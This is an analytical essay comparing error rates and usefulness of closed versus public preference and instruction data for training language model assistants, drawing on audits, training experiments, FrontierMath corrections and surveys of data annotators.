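The 6% is easier to interpret. It suggests how often one of OpenAI's paid contractors, working without help, would substantially downgrade an answer that another contractor had called flawless. The share of faulty answers could be higher, because both contractors might miss the same fault.

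Other parts of the study suggest that they often would. Contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's data reviewed code containing planted bugs. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT did when it was prompted to write critiques, even though it had no special training as a critic. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

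The team also ran a test with known right answers. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, each with one solution that passed the automatic tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Accuracy fell as the problems became harder, and critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had to generate many solutions to find such pairs, so these were harder than most comparisons that annotators face, but developers now pay experts for this kind of material.

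Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, especially when the code came from poorly rated answers in ChatGPT's training set. They agreed much more often when they had a description of a planted bug. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement that looks like a difference in taste comes from missing information.

This remains unusually good evidence about closed data, because OpenAI examined data it used to train its product and published an unflattering result. The main limitation in comparing it with HH-RLHF is that it covers ratings of single answers, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT's annotators picked the wrong answer from a pair.

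### Mistakes by professional annotators

A smaller company, SaluteDevices in Moscow, has reported errors in its preference labels. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, describe the company's private dataset of about 200,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on the labels and looked for pairs in which it scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. They examined these pairs in detail and found that many of the human labels were wrong. They conclude that even professionals' labels often contain ambiguous choices "and sometimes just errors".

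Kutalev and Markoff do not say how many pairs they examined or how many were wrong, so their account shows only that such errors exist. They also had some reason to stress the drawbacks of human labelling, because they were proposing a cheaper way to assemble preference data from existing sets. Still, they found the errors in their own employer's data and had access to its labelling criteria.

A search like theirs can find only labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset. If annotators share a bias, a reward model trained on their labels will learn it, and its predictions will agree with the biased labels. In the SaluteDevices data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56–78% of pairs, depending on the task, with the 78% coming from summaries, even though the company had listed conciseness among its criteria. Many of those labels may be correct, since completeness ranked higher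 on the list, but comparing them with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels could not show whether they are.

The company also had GPT-4 and its own model label a test set. The models' choices matched the human ones about half the time, no better than chance. Either the models were poor judges or the human labels were very noisy, and the match rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

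For a later set of about 11,000 pairs, SaluteDevices had three annotators label every pair and kept only the pairs they all agreed on. This should remove most careless mistakes, but it also removes questions on which reasonable people disagree, so the dataset is cleaner partly because it covers less.

### What developers say about cleaning

Larger developers describe their checks in more general terms. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta assessed the preference data it collected, refined its prompts and gave annotators feedback. Annotators compared answers from two different models. Some prompts also had an edited answer, which ranked above the other two.

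*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' publications, reports that Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training its Llama 3 reward model. Meta also removed answers with too many emojis or apologies, low-quality and easy examples, and examples that nearly duplicated others in meaning. According to the survey, it is unclear whether these last steps covered preference data or only instruction data. For Llama 4, released in 2025, the survey quotes a vaguer statement from the model card about using classifiers built on language models to select "high-quality prompts and responses".

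Some of these steps would raise agreement without correcting any labels. Removing pairs of similar answers removes many likely disagreements, because such answers are hard to choose between. Anthropic similarly left out of HH-RLHF the comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. A confident but wrong choice between two very different answers would pass both filters. Removing emojis and apologies improves the style of the answers, which matters to users but has little to do with whether a label is right.

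Classifiers could in principle catch wrong labels, but how many they catch depends on what they were trained to recognise, and outsiders can't judge that from a phrase such as "high-quality". Meta's statements are decent evidence that it worked on its data. To learn whether the result was cleaner than a public dataset, an outsider would also need the share of faulty records before and after cleaning, and the statements include neither figure.

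Meta also wrote that most of its training data for Llama 3 came from models. This is another reason not to judge current datasets by agreement rates from 2020 to 2022. A 27% disagreement rate among human annotators is weak evidence about the errors in an answer that one model wrote and another selected.

### Expert work that still contained errors

People who expect closed data to be clean often reason that developers can pay experts to produce it. Mathematics is one place to test this reasoning, because a problem usually has a right answer that somebody can eventually check. FrontierMath is a set of math problems for testing AI models. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and others reviewed them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve.

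FrontierMath was also largely closed. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions for all but 50.

Reviewers who rechecked a random subsample of FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI initially found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate Epoch AI described as comparable to other major benchmarks. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI wrote in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it believed most of the flags were valid and that it would publish corrected scores after a thorough human review. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

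Epoch AI's changelog for the new version makes it possible to break this down. Tier 4 contains the research-level problems, and the lower tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate work.

| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The hardest problems were no more likely to need changes than the others, but there were only 50 of them, so a moderate difference could easily have been missed. Some corrections may have fixed something less serious than a wrong answer.

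The jump from about 5% to 42% matters more for closed training data than the 42% itself. Epoch AI had paid experts, had other experts review their work, and then checked a random sample again, as a careful developer might. That sample suggested an error rate of about 5%, which was apparently far too low. The standard for what counted as an error and the set of problems may both have changed between the reviews, but those changes would have to be large to explain an eightfold difference. The critic study found a similar contrast between 6% without help and 24% with it, though the selection of flagged answers accounts for an unknown part of that gap. When a developer reports that second reviewers found few errors in difficult material, the result may therefore mostly reflect the reviewers' limited ability to find them.

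FrontierMath is a test set, so its error rate is only indirect evidence about training data. Its problems are much harder than most of what users ask an assistant, so their writers had more chances to make mistakes. But each problem also received far more expert attention than a preference pair that one annotator labels and nobody revisits. It is therefore hard to say whether the error rate in ordinary training data should be higher or lower than 42%.

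Developers also have more incentive to find errors in test sets than in training data. A wrong answer in a test set lowers the score of every model that solves the problem correctly, so developers who care about their scores have a reason to complain. The effect of one wrong label among hundreds of thousands of training pairs is small, and nobody is likely to trace it back to the label.

The analogy is closest for the automatic checkers that developers now use in training, because if the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the checker misgrades the model every time that problem comes up.

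## What training experiments show

FrontierMath's history suggests that expert reviewers can miss most of the errors in difficult material, so checking labels has limits even for a developer with full access to its own data. Another way to compare two datasets is to train a model on each. The better dataset should produce the better model, even if no one can find the faulty records. But only the developer can train on a closed dataset, and no developer seems to have published a controlled comparison with a public one. The existing experiments each answer part of the question.

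### The ideal experiment

In the ideal experiment, researchers train one copy of a base model on closed data and another on public data, using the same method, number of records and prompts. They then give both models a test that neither dataset's makers wrote. Any reliable difference between the models must come from the datasets' answers and labels.

These restrictions also hide some real advantages. Making the datasets equal in size keeps one from doing better only because it is larger, but a developer with a large budget can collect more data. Using the same prompts isolates the effect of the labels and answers, but the comparison would then miss the benefit of better prompt coverage. It would therefore make sense to run the comparison with and without these two restrictions, and on several base models, since Code-Preference-Pairs harmed one starting model much more than another.

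Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came close to this design for public data. They used DPO to train copies of a 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, on 14 preference datasets (counting two versions of UltraFeedback) and tested each copy on 11 benchmarks. They did not equalise the datasets' sizes. The model averaged 56.8 before this training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after it. The lowest average came from volunteers' votes on the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, and the highest from UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 pairs raised the average to 58.1, while training on only 9,270 pairs from the first HelpSteer raised it to 58.0.

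The best public dataset beat the worst by almost ten points. By comparison, replacing DPO with a reward model and reinforcement learning gained an average of 0.7 points on the same data. A closed dataset that produced a score of 59 in this experiment would have beaten most of the public datasets but scored below UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Whether closed data looks better than public data can therefore depend on which public dataset it is compared with.

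### Meta's comparison

The closest published case that includes closed data is *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as in HH-RLHF. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better.

For the safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of these pairs both answers were unsafe, so the preferred one was too. Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of the preferred "harmless" answers in HH-RLHF harmful. The two teams used different definitions, and Meta's annotators were deliberately writing hostile prompts, but Meta's private data clearly had the same kind of problem. Meta's advantage was that it could tell from its records which pairs were affected. Meta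 also left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Meta's remarks on instruction data in *Llama 2* are often the best support for the view that closed data is better. Meta found that many outside datasets lacked diversity and quality, particularly for conversation. It set aside millions of outside examples and used far fewer from its own vendors. It stopped after 27,540 and reported that its results "notably improved". This is direct experience of replacing public data with closed data, but *Llama 2* gives no scores for the comparison, and the change affected the size and style of the data as well as its quality. Meta also found that data from different vendors led to markedly different models, so paying for data did not guarantee a particular standard.

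The report does give scores for reward models. The table shows how often each model preferred the same answer as the annotator, in percent.

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | OpenAI summaries | Stanford forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 54.7 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
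| GPT-4, prompted to choose | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 |

One of Meta's two models has the best score in every column, but the table can't show that Meta's data was responsible. Meta built its reward models from Llama 2 chat models, while the two public reward models came from older model families. Meta also used public data to train its models. For instance, it trained the safety model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons before running the Anthropic test. To isolate the effect of the closed data, Meta would have had to train the same model once on its own comparisons and once on public ones.

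Meta had 1.4 million comparisons of its own, but it kept the public preference data because it saw no harm from it and thought it might help the reward models generalise. *Decoding Alignment* found no information about the practice in Meta's later publications, so it is unclear whether the company still mixes public data with its own.

### What a score on a noisy test means

In the table, SteamSHP-XL also did best on the test from its own developers' dataset, scoring 75.7% on the Stanford test and no more than 66.8% on any other. A test set from the same source as the training data shares its annotators and instructions, and therefore their mistakes. Suppose annotators wrongly prefer the longer answer in 10% of pairs. A reward model that always chose the better answer would score 90% on their labels, while one that had learned to make the same mistakes would score 100% despite being right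 only 90% of the time.

Random mistakes in a test set have a different effect, which is to lower every good model's score. Let q be the share of pairs on which a reward model is really right, and e the share of test labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the formula for agreement between two annotators becomes:

measured accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

A model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% if a fifth of the test labels are wrong (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If only a tenth are wrong, the same model scores 82%. A developer with a cleaner private test set can therefore report a score eight points higher than a rival that tests an equally good model on a noisier public set. Noise also narrows the gaps between models. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, only six points behind the 90% model.

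The formula can't be used to estimate label errors from a score alone, because the score also depends on how often the model is really right. Meta's helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness test and 63.2% on Meta's. If it was really right 90% of the time on both, about 22% of Anthropic's labels and about a third of Meta's were wrong. But Meta's pairs may have been harder. If 22% of the labels were wrong in both tests, a true accuracy of about 74% on Meta's pairs would also produce the 63.2% score.

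There is good evidence that many of Meta's pairs were hard. On Meta's own test set, the helpfulness model agreed with 80.7% of labels where the annotator judged one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% where the difference was negligible. For the safety model, the figures were 94.3% and 55.3%. If a model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, its score can't exceed the share of correct labels, 1 − e, so random errors can have affected at most about 6% of the labels on the clear-cut safety pairs. This is a rare indication that part of a closed dataset was fairly clean, but it covers only the easiest part and doesn't rule out mistakes that the model learned from the same annotators.

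*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists noise rates for several datasets, including 35.5–36.8% for Meta's. These rates are 100% minus the scores of Meta's two reward models on Meta's own data, 64.5% and 63.2%. This method counts every disagreement between the reward model and the label as a faulty label, even when the reward model was wrong or the answers were nearly equal, so it would be unfair to use the figure as evidence that closed data is poorly labeled.

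### How much wrong labels matter

Gao and colleagues also measured the effect of deliberately adding labeling errors. They treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and reversed a chosen share of them. They then used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the altered labels and counted how often its answers beat those it gave before training.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong but did harm at 50%, when the labels carry no information. The paper's abstract mentions the 30-point drop, but the audits of HH-RLHF that looked for wrong labels in random pairs estimated error rates of roughly 15–25%, where additional errors have a much smaller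 effect.

Reversing labels at random, reversing them more often for close pairs, and adding random errors to the scores behind the labels did similar damage. None of this noise was a consistent bias, such as a preference for long or hedging answers. Random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, but a model can learn a consistent bias as if it were part of the task, so the results may understate how serious real errors are.

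Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and found that reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy. The formula for noisy tests helps explain why. If careful readers would prefer answer A 90% of the time, reversing 30% of their labels lowers that figure to 66%. A reward model that learns the lower figure still ranks A first, but with a smaller lead. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so it barely changes. Shen and colleagues saw the models' predictions move towards 50% as they added noise. Because reinforcement learning also uses the size of the lead, an assistant trained with these reward models may get worse by more than the accuracy figures suggest.

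The predictions drifted sooner for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback, perhaps because HH-RLHF had more wrong labels to begin with. But the datasets also differed in other ways. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning, and the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of how many pairs the researchers used. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The two answers in each pair were also much more alike in HH-RLHF. Training on pairs with less similar answers helped the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

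These results suggest that cleaner labels don't necessarily produce much better models. Closed data could have half as many random errors as public data and still produce an assistant that is only slightly better. If two datasets produce similar models, their error rates could still be quite different.

### What cleaning public data achieves

If errors were the main problem with public data, removing them should help noticeably. *Clean First, Align Later* tested 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. The most consistent method scored each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. A variant kept these pairs but reversed their labels. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. They repeated the removal experiment with four other base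 models.

| Dataset | Score without cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed | Other base models that improved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 | 4 of 4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 | 4 of 4 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 | 2 of 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 | 1 of 4 |

Removal improved results on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF with every model. On HelpSteer2, the improvement nearly disappeared with other base models, of which only Mistral-7B gained, from 4.722 to 4.726. This may be because a carefully made vendor dataset such as HelpSteer2 leaves little for automatic cleaning to fix. If so, closed vendor data may not have far fewer label errors than HelpSteer2.

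There is another explanation, however. The six reward models came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, where *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Some popular training mixtures include HelpSteer2 itself, and reward models already trained on its labels would be poor at spotting mistakes in them. The reward model that scored the results may also have shared some of the committee's preferences, in which case part of the gain on HH-RLHF comes from making the data agree with reward models in general. GPT-4o also compared the answers and rated the model trained on cleaned HH-RLHF at least as good as the original 70.5% of the time, but that figure includes ties.

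Reversing the suspect labels made results worse on three of the four datasets. The researchers read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so swapping the labels can't help. Some of the suspect labels were already correct. A developer that reverses suspect labels in its private data could therefore make the data worse.

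Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, took a simpler approach and discarded whole datasets. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on up to 10,000 pairs from each of 12 public preference datasets and kept the six datasets whose models scored best on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The six included OpenAI's summary comparisons and HH-RLHF, despite the faults that auditors have documented in HH-RLHF. With only 80 questions, though, small differences in rank could easily be due to chance.

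They also tried several ways of selecting the best 10,000 pairs from a mixture of these datasets, but none did as well as a random 100,000 pairs. This fits the noise experiments, in which models tolerated many random errors, and suggests that cleaning too strictly can do more harm than good.

### Public data against the official models

Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between public and closed data. Google and Meta had each released a base model and an assistant trained from it on closed data. The researchers trained their own assistants from the same base models on public data.

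| Assistant | Alignment data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | OpenLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, official | Closed | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.63 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2B, Yu and colleagues | Public | 5.0 | 9.6 | 6.75 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, official | Closed | 20.6 | 22.9 | 8.00 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues | Public | 22.0 | 26.8 | 8.19 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, official | Closed | 41.1 | 34.4 | 8.95 | 74.0 |

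The assistants trained on public data scored higher on all four benchmarks, although the 8B model's 1.4-point lead on Arena-Hard is small enough to be due to chance. Closed data was not necessary to reach these scores. It is less clear that the public data was better, because the training methods also differed and the researchers used MT-Bench to choose their datasets, and Arena-Hard and OpenLLM to tune their training recipe. Meta and Google also had to build products for the public, and none of the four benchmarks is mainly a test of safety.

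The public data also depends partly on closed data. SlimOrca, one of the instruction datasets in the mixture, contains about 500,000 answers written by GPT-4, and GPT-4 models supplied many of the preference labels. OpenAI trained those models on its own closed data, so a model that learns from their answers benefits from that data indirectly. The scoring may also have favored such a model, because GPT-4 models judge Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

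The differences among the better public instruction datasets now seem modest. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with identical settings on Tulu-3-SFT-Mix, the instruction data for the open Tülu 3 models, and on SmolTalk, a more conversational set. The average over 14 benchmarks rose from 41.7 to 50.3 with Tulu and 51.4 with SmolTalk, though Tulu was slightly better for code. The researchers then combined examples from both datasets that a language model had rated highly. The resulting mixture was 14% smaller than Tulu and matched or beat the originals on key benchmarks. To support the stronger claims about private data, a closed dataset would need to outperform these mixtures rather than HH-RLHF.

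HelpSteer3-Preference is a well-funded public dataset. Nvidia had three to five annotators judge each of 40,476 pairs, with specialists for science, code and languages other than English, and discarded pairs on which even the three closest judgments differed widely. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on this dataset and three other public ones, then tested it on two reward-model benchmarks.

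| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The paper reports that HelpSteer3 leads the best older dataset by more than five points, but that figure uses whichever part of HelpSteer3 scored best on each benchmark. The whole dataset leads HelpSteer2-Preference, which is less than a quarter of its size, by only 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on JudgeBench. At least on these tests, more data from more specialised annotators had a smaller effect than the reported lead suggests.

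A reward model trained only on the code part of the dataset scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, while one trained on the full dataset scored 71.4%. Nvidia had told its code annotators to consider comments and style as well as correctness, but JudgeBench scores only correctness. The labels may have followed Nvidia's instructions and still taught the model to do poorly on this test. A model trained on a closed dataset could do poorly on a public benchmark for the same reason.

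Wang and colleagues then used their English reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further. Its score on Arena-Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0, above GPT-4o (79.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.2). This is strong evidence that public preference data can improve a good assistant. But Meta had already trained the starting model with its own alignment data, so the result came from closed and public data together. The two comparison models also date from 2024, so the result does not show that public data is as good as the data behind later assistants.

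Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators verified a small set using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more pairs, with human verdicts on similar pairs as examples, and reward models then sorted through the rest. The 8-billion-parameter reward model they built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 70.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 70.8%.

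Even Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9%, just ahead of Claude. This doesn't show that Skywork's data is cleaner than Anthropic's, because Skywork trained its model specifically to score answers, while Anthropic trained Claude to write them. The same problem affects the 2023 comparison in which Meta's reward models beat GPT-4.

### Contaminated and worn-out tests

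A dataset can also produce high scores because it contains the test questions. This is a serious risk when someone pools dozens of public datasets, since benchmark makers often draw on the same sources. For this reason, *Clean First, Align Later* chose only uncontaminated reward models for its committee. The Tulu and SmolTalk teams searched their data for sequences of words shared with benchmarks and removed the matches. This method catches copied questions but can miss paraphrases.

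Training data can resemble a test without copying it. About a fifth of the instruction examples that Yu and colleagues used came from MetaMathQA, which consists of rewritten questions from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. Even if none of the original questions were test questions, training on rewritten versions helps most on benchmarks of the same type. This may partly explain their lead on OpenLLM.

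Another weakness of RewardBench is that a reward model can pick the correct answer in some mathematics pairs from its formatting, because the correct answer appears in a box and the wrong one after the words "# Answer". Liu and colleagues found that models whose RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve on other benchmarks.

Outsiders can search a public dataset for test questions, but they have to rely on the developer's word about a closed one. Contamination is therefore harder to rule out when an official assistant trained on closed data beats one trained on public data than when the public-data assistant wins.

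### Why a stronger model doesn't prove better data

The official Llama-3-70B assistant scored 41.1 on Arena-Hard and the official 8B assistant scored 20.6, although Meta used the same sequence of training methods for both. Replacing Meta's closed data and methods with public ones changed the 8B score by only 1.4 points. If the alignment data for the two official models was similar, as seems likely, most of the 20-point gap came from the base model. Someone who compared the 70B assistant with a smaller one trained on public data could easily mistake the effect of model size for an effect of the data.

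Preference data can also be less useful for models other than the one it was collected for. Meta gathered comparisons of answers from its latest model before each new round of training, because a reward model trained on older answers can quickly lose accuracy. These comparisons address the mistakes that the latest model makes. For example, comparisons that penalise invented references are useful for training an assistant that keeps inventing them, but they would teach little to one that rarely does this and instead often gets arithmetic wrong.

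Yu and colleagues give some idea of the size of the effect. They first trained Gemma-2B on 10,000 existing public pairs, and it scored 12.7 on an easier version of Arena-Hard. They then collected 10,000 pairs of the model's own answers, had a small reward model label them, and trained on those. The score rose to 14.6, close to the 14.9 it reached with 100,000 existing pairs. The new pairs made almost no difference on OpenLLM, which tests knowledge and reasoning.

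10,000 on-policy pairs improved chat nearly as much as another 90,000 ordinary ones, even though no human had checked their labels. To distinguish this advantage from the effect of cleaner labels, someone would have to train each of two models separately on its own data and on the other's, which is one reason for developers to consider exchanging datasets. If each model did best with its own data, the advantage would come from the data's fit to the model. If both did best with the same dataset, that dataset would probably be better overall.

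## How paid data is produced, according to buyers and workers

A developer that wants comparisons of its latest model's answers has to collect them while still training that model, and it usually pays a data vendor to do the work. Buyers and workers can describe how such a dataset is made, including how much of it the buyer throws away. Their accounts help explain how errors get into paid data and how developers might remove them, but include no error rates.

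### From the contract to the first delivery

Lambert describes the process from the buyer's side, using the example of a contract for about $500,000 with six weeks of deliveries. The buyer first has to find a vendor with enough people available. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Vendors also often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The default contract often forbids the buyer to release the data.

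The buyer and vendor then agree on long, written instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. For the question about the Moon's phases, the instructions might specify whether a simplification that suits a ten-year-old counts as an inaccuracy. The buyer also needs its training code and tests ready before the first delivery, because otherwise it can't tell the vendor what to change.

Batches arrive weekly. Teams use the first weeks to adjust the task and hope to see the data improving the model by week four or five. At $10 per comparison, $500,000 would buy 50,000 comparisons, or more than 8,000 a week. Reading them all at two minutes each would take seven people working full time, so a small team would have to rely on samples and automatic checks.

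Many developers now buy more than comparisons. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data industry from a Chinese technology news site, describes purchases that combine a task, a simulated workplace and a way to grade the result. To teach a model to arrange a business trip, the vendor might build a working mailbox, calendar and booking system. A program can confirm that the model sent an email, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked the attachment. Experts therefore write grading criteria, sometimes 40 or more for one task.

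A vice-president at Mercor, a large American vendor, told Huxiu that some datasets are exclusive to one laboratory and that vendors can sell others to several. Competing companies may therefore use some of the same closed data, which would lack the advantage of fitting one developer's model.

### Data bought and data kept

Since buyers tend to discard more of the early batches, the data a developer keeps may be much better than the data it bought. For example, if six equal batches contain 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% faulty records, about 18% of the whole purchase is faulty, but only about 14% of what remains after the first two batches are discarded. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model.

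Checking individual records could further lower the share that are faulty, depending on how many faults the check catches. Suppose 20 of every 100 records are faulty, and a check wrongly removes 5% of the sound ones. If it catches half of the faulty records, 12% of the remaining records are faulty. If it catches only a fifth, 17% are still faulty, and the buyer has paid for little improvement. FrontierMath's reviewers seem to have missed most of the errors in difficult material, so the second case is realistic for expert work.

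Huxiu reports that model developers have started to calculate the return on their data purchases and to run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a dataset and compare the results. Some have blacklisted vendors after finding their data disorganized. Sellers ask as much as 1,000–3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions, so 10,000 records could cost 10–30 million yuan, which helps explain why buyers are checking. This is one article, based partly on unnamed industry sources and largely about the Chinese market, but it fits Lambert's description of buyers who expect to reject some of the data they receive.

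The noise experiments suggest that a batch with a fifth of its labels wrong might still improve the model and pass an ablation. More detailed testing can show more about where data helps. One researcher told Huxiu about a team that divides its model's skills into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 specialised settings, then adds data for each and looks for improvement. But a model could improve at contract law without the team learning how many of those labels were wrong.

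Public datasets such as HelpSteer3 also go through selection. A fair comparison would be between the records a developer trained on and those a public project released. Complaints from people who worked on early batches may concern data that neither the developer nor the project kept.

### What workers say about time and instructions

The most detailed evidence from workers comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report that the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced on 30 September. The union (AWU-CWA), which organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, produced it with TechEquity, a campaign group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks.

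The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most commonly Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and earned a median of $15 an hour. Some trained or evaluated language models, while others rated search results or checked content for safety, so only some of the answers concern alignment data.

| Subject | Responses |
|---|---|
| Standards for staying in good standing | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
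| Training | Highly effective 15%, moderately effective 49%, not effective 36% |
| Tasks without adequate training | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |
| Expected task times (asked of the 69% who have them) | More than half said the times are often too short for accurate work |

According to the report's summary, 87% of respondents "are regularly assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained". That figure includes everyone who did not answer "never", even people who have this happen about once a month. The share who reported it several times a week or more, 46%, is a better measure of how often inadequate training is a serious problem.

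None of these percentages is a good estimate for the whole workforce. People with grievances are more likely to answer a survey that a union circulates, and the union wants policymakers to act on the results. The descriptions of particular practices are more useful, especially when workers at different vendors describe the same practice.

One such practice is withholding pay for work that runs over a time limit. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described projects with an average of five minutes per task that included essay-length texts to read, grade and comment on. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,000 words takes four minutes, which leaves one minute for grading and commenting. On some projects, a task expired when the worker exceeded the maximum time, and the worker earned nothing for it. A Telus worker reported a similar rule for reviewing videos.

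bianet, a Turkish news site, published a similar account in 2026. A communications specialist it calls Victoria had a contract to help train a leading laboratory's models. She said the client sharply reduced the time for each task, and that she and her colleagues received no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and she went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks.

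Short deadlines probably make annotators more likely to miss errors in fluent answers, such as the unverifiable material that was given the highest score in HelpSteer2. OpenAI's contractors missed planted bugs even though they had far more time.

More than 60% of survey respondents said they at least occasionally skip tasks or pass them on because the expected time is too short, and 33% said they do so frequently every week. Skipping may protect accuracy, because workers who skip a difficult task don't have to guess. But if everyone with the same deadline skips the long or difficult tasks, the dataset may contain too few of them.

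Workers also complain that instructions keep changing. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. Victoria said that grading criteria changed constantly and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them. HH-RLHF showed that vague instructions can visibly affect a dataset.

Lambert's account suggests a more innocent explanation for some of the revisions, which is that buyers use the first weeks of a contract to find out what is wrong with their instructions. Workers experience this as a series of unexplained changes. The revisions do no harm if the buyer discards the earlier labels or has them redone. Otherwise, the dataset mixes labels made under different rules, and some that were correct when they were made may be wrong under the later instructions.

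According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage people rating its Gemini model to skip content if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows no medicine can still judge whether a medical answer is clear, but that rating is misleading if the developer treats it as a judgement of the whole answer.

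Working conditions vary between vendors. bianet also interviewed Deniz, who spent two years on a team of 30 at Yandex, the Russian search company. Yandex pays experts much less than Mercor or Outlier but has a reputation for stability and strong team leaders. Deniz was mostly positive about the work until the project ended without warning. An experienced, well-supervised team could produce better labels than highly paid strangers who join for two months, so a vendor's price may not reliably indicate the quality of its data.

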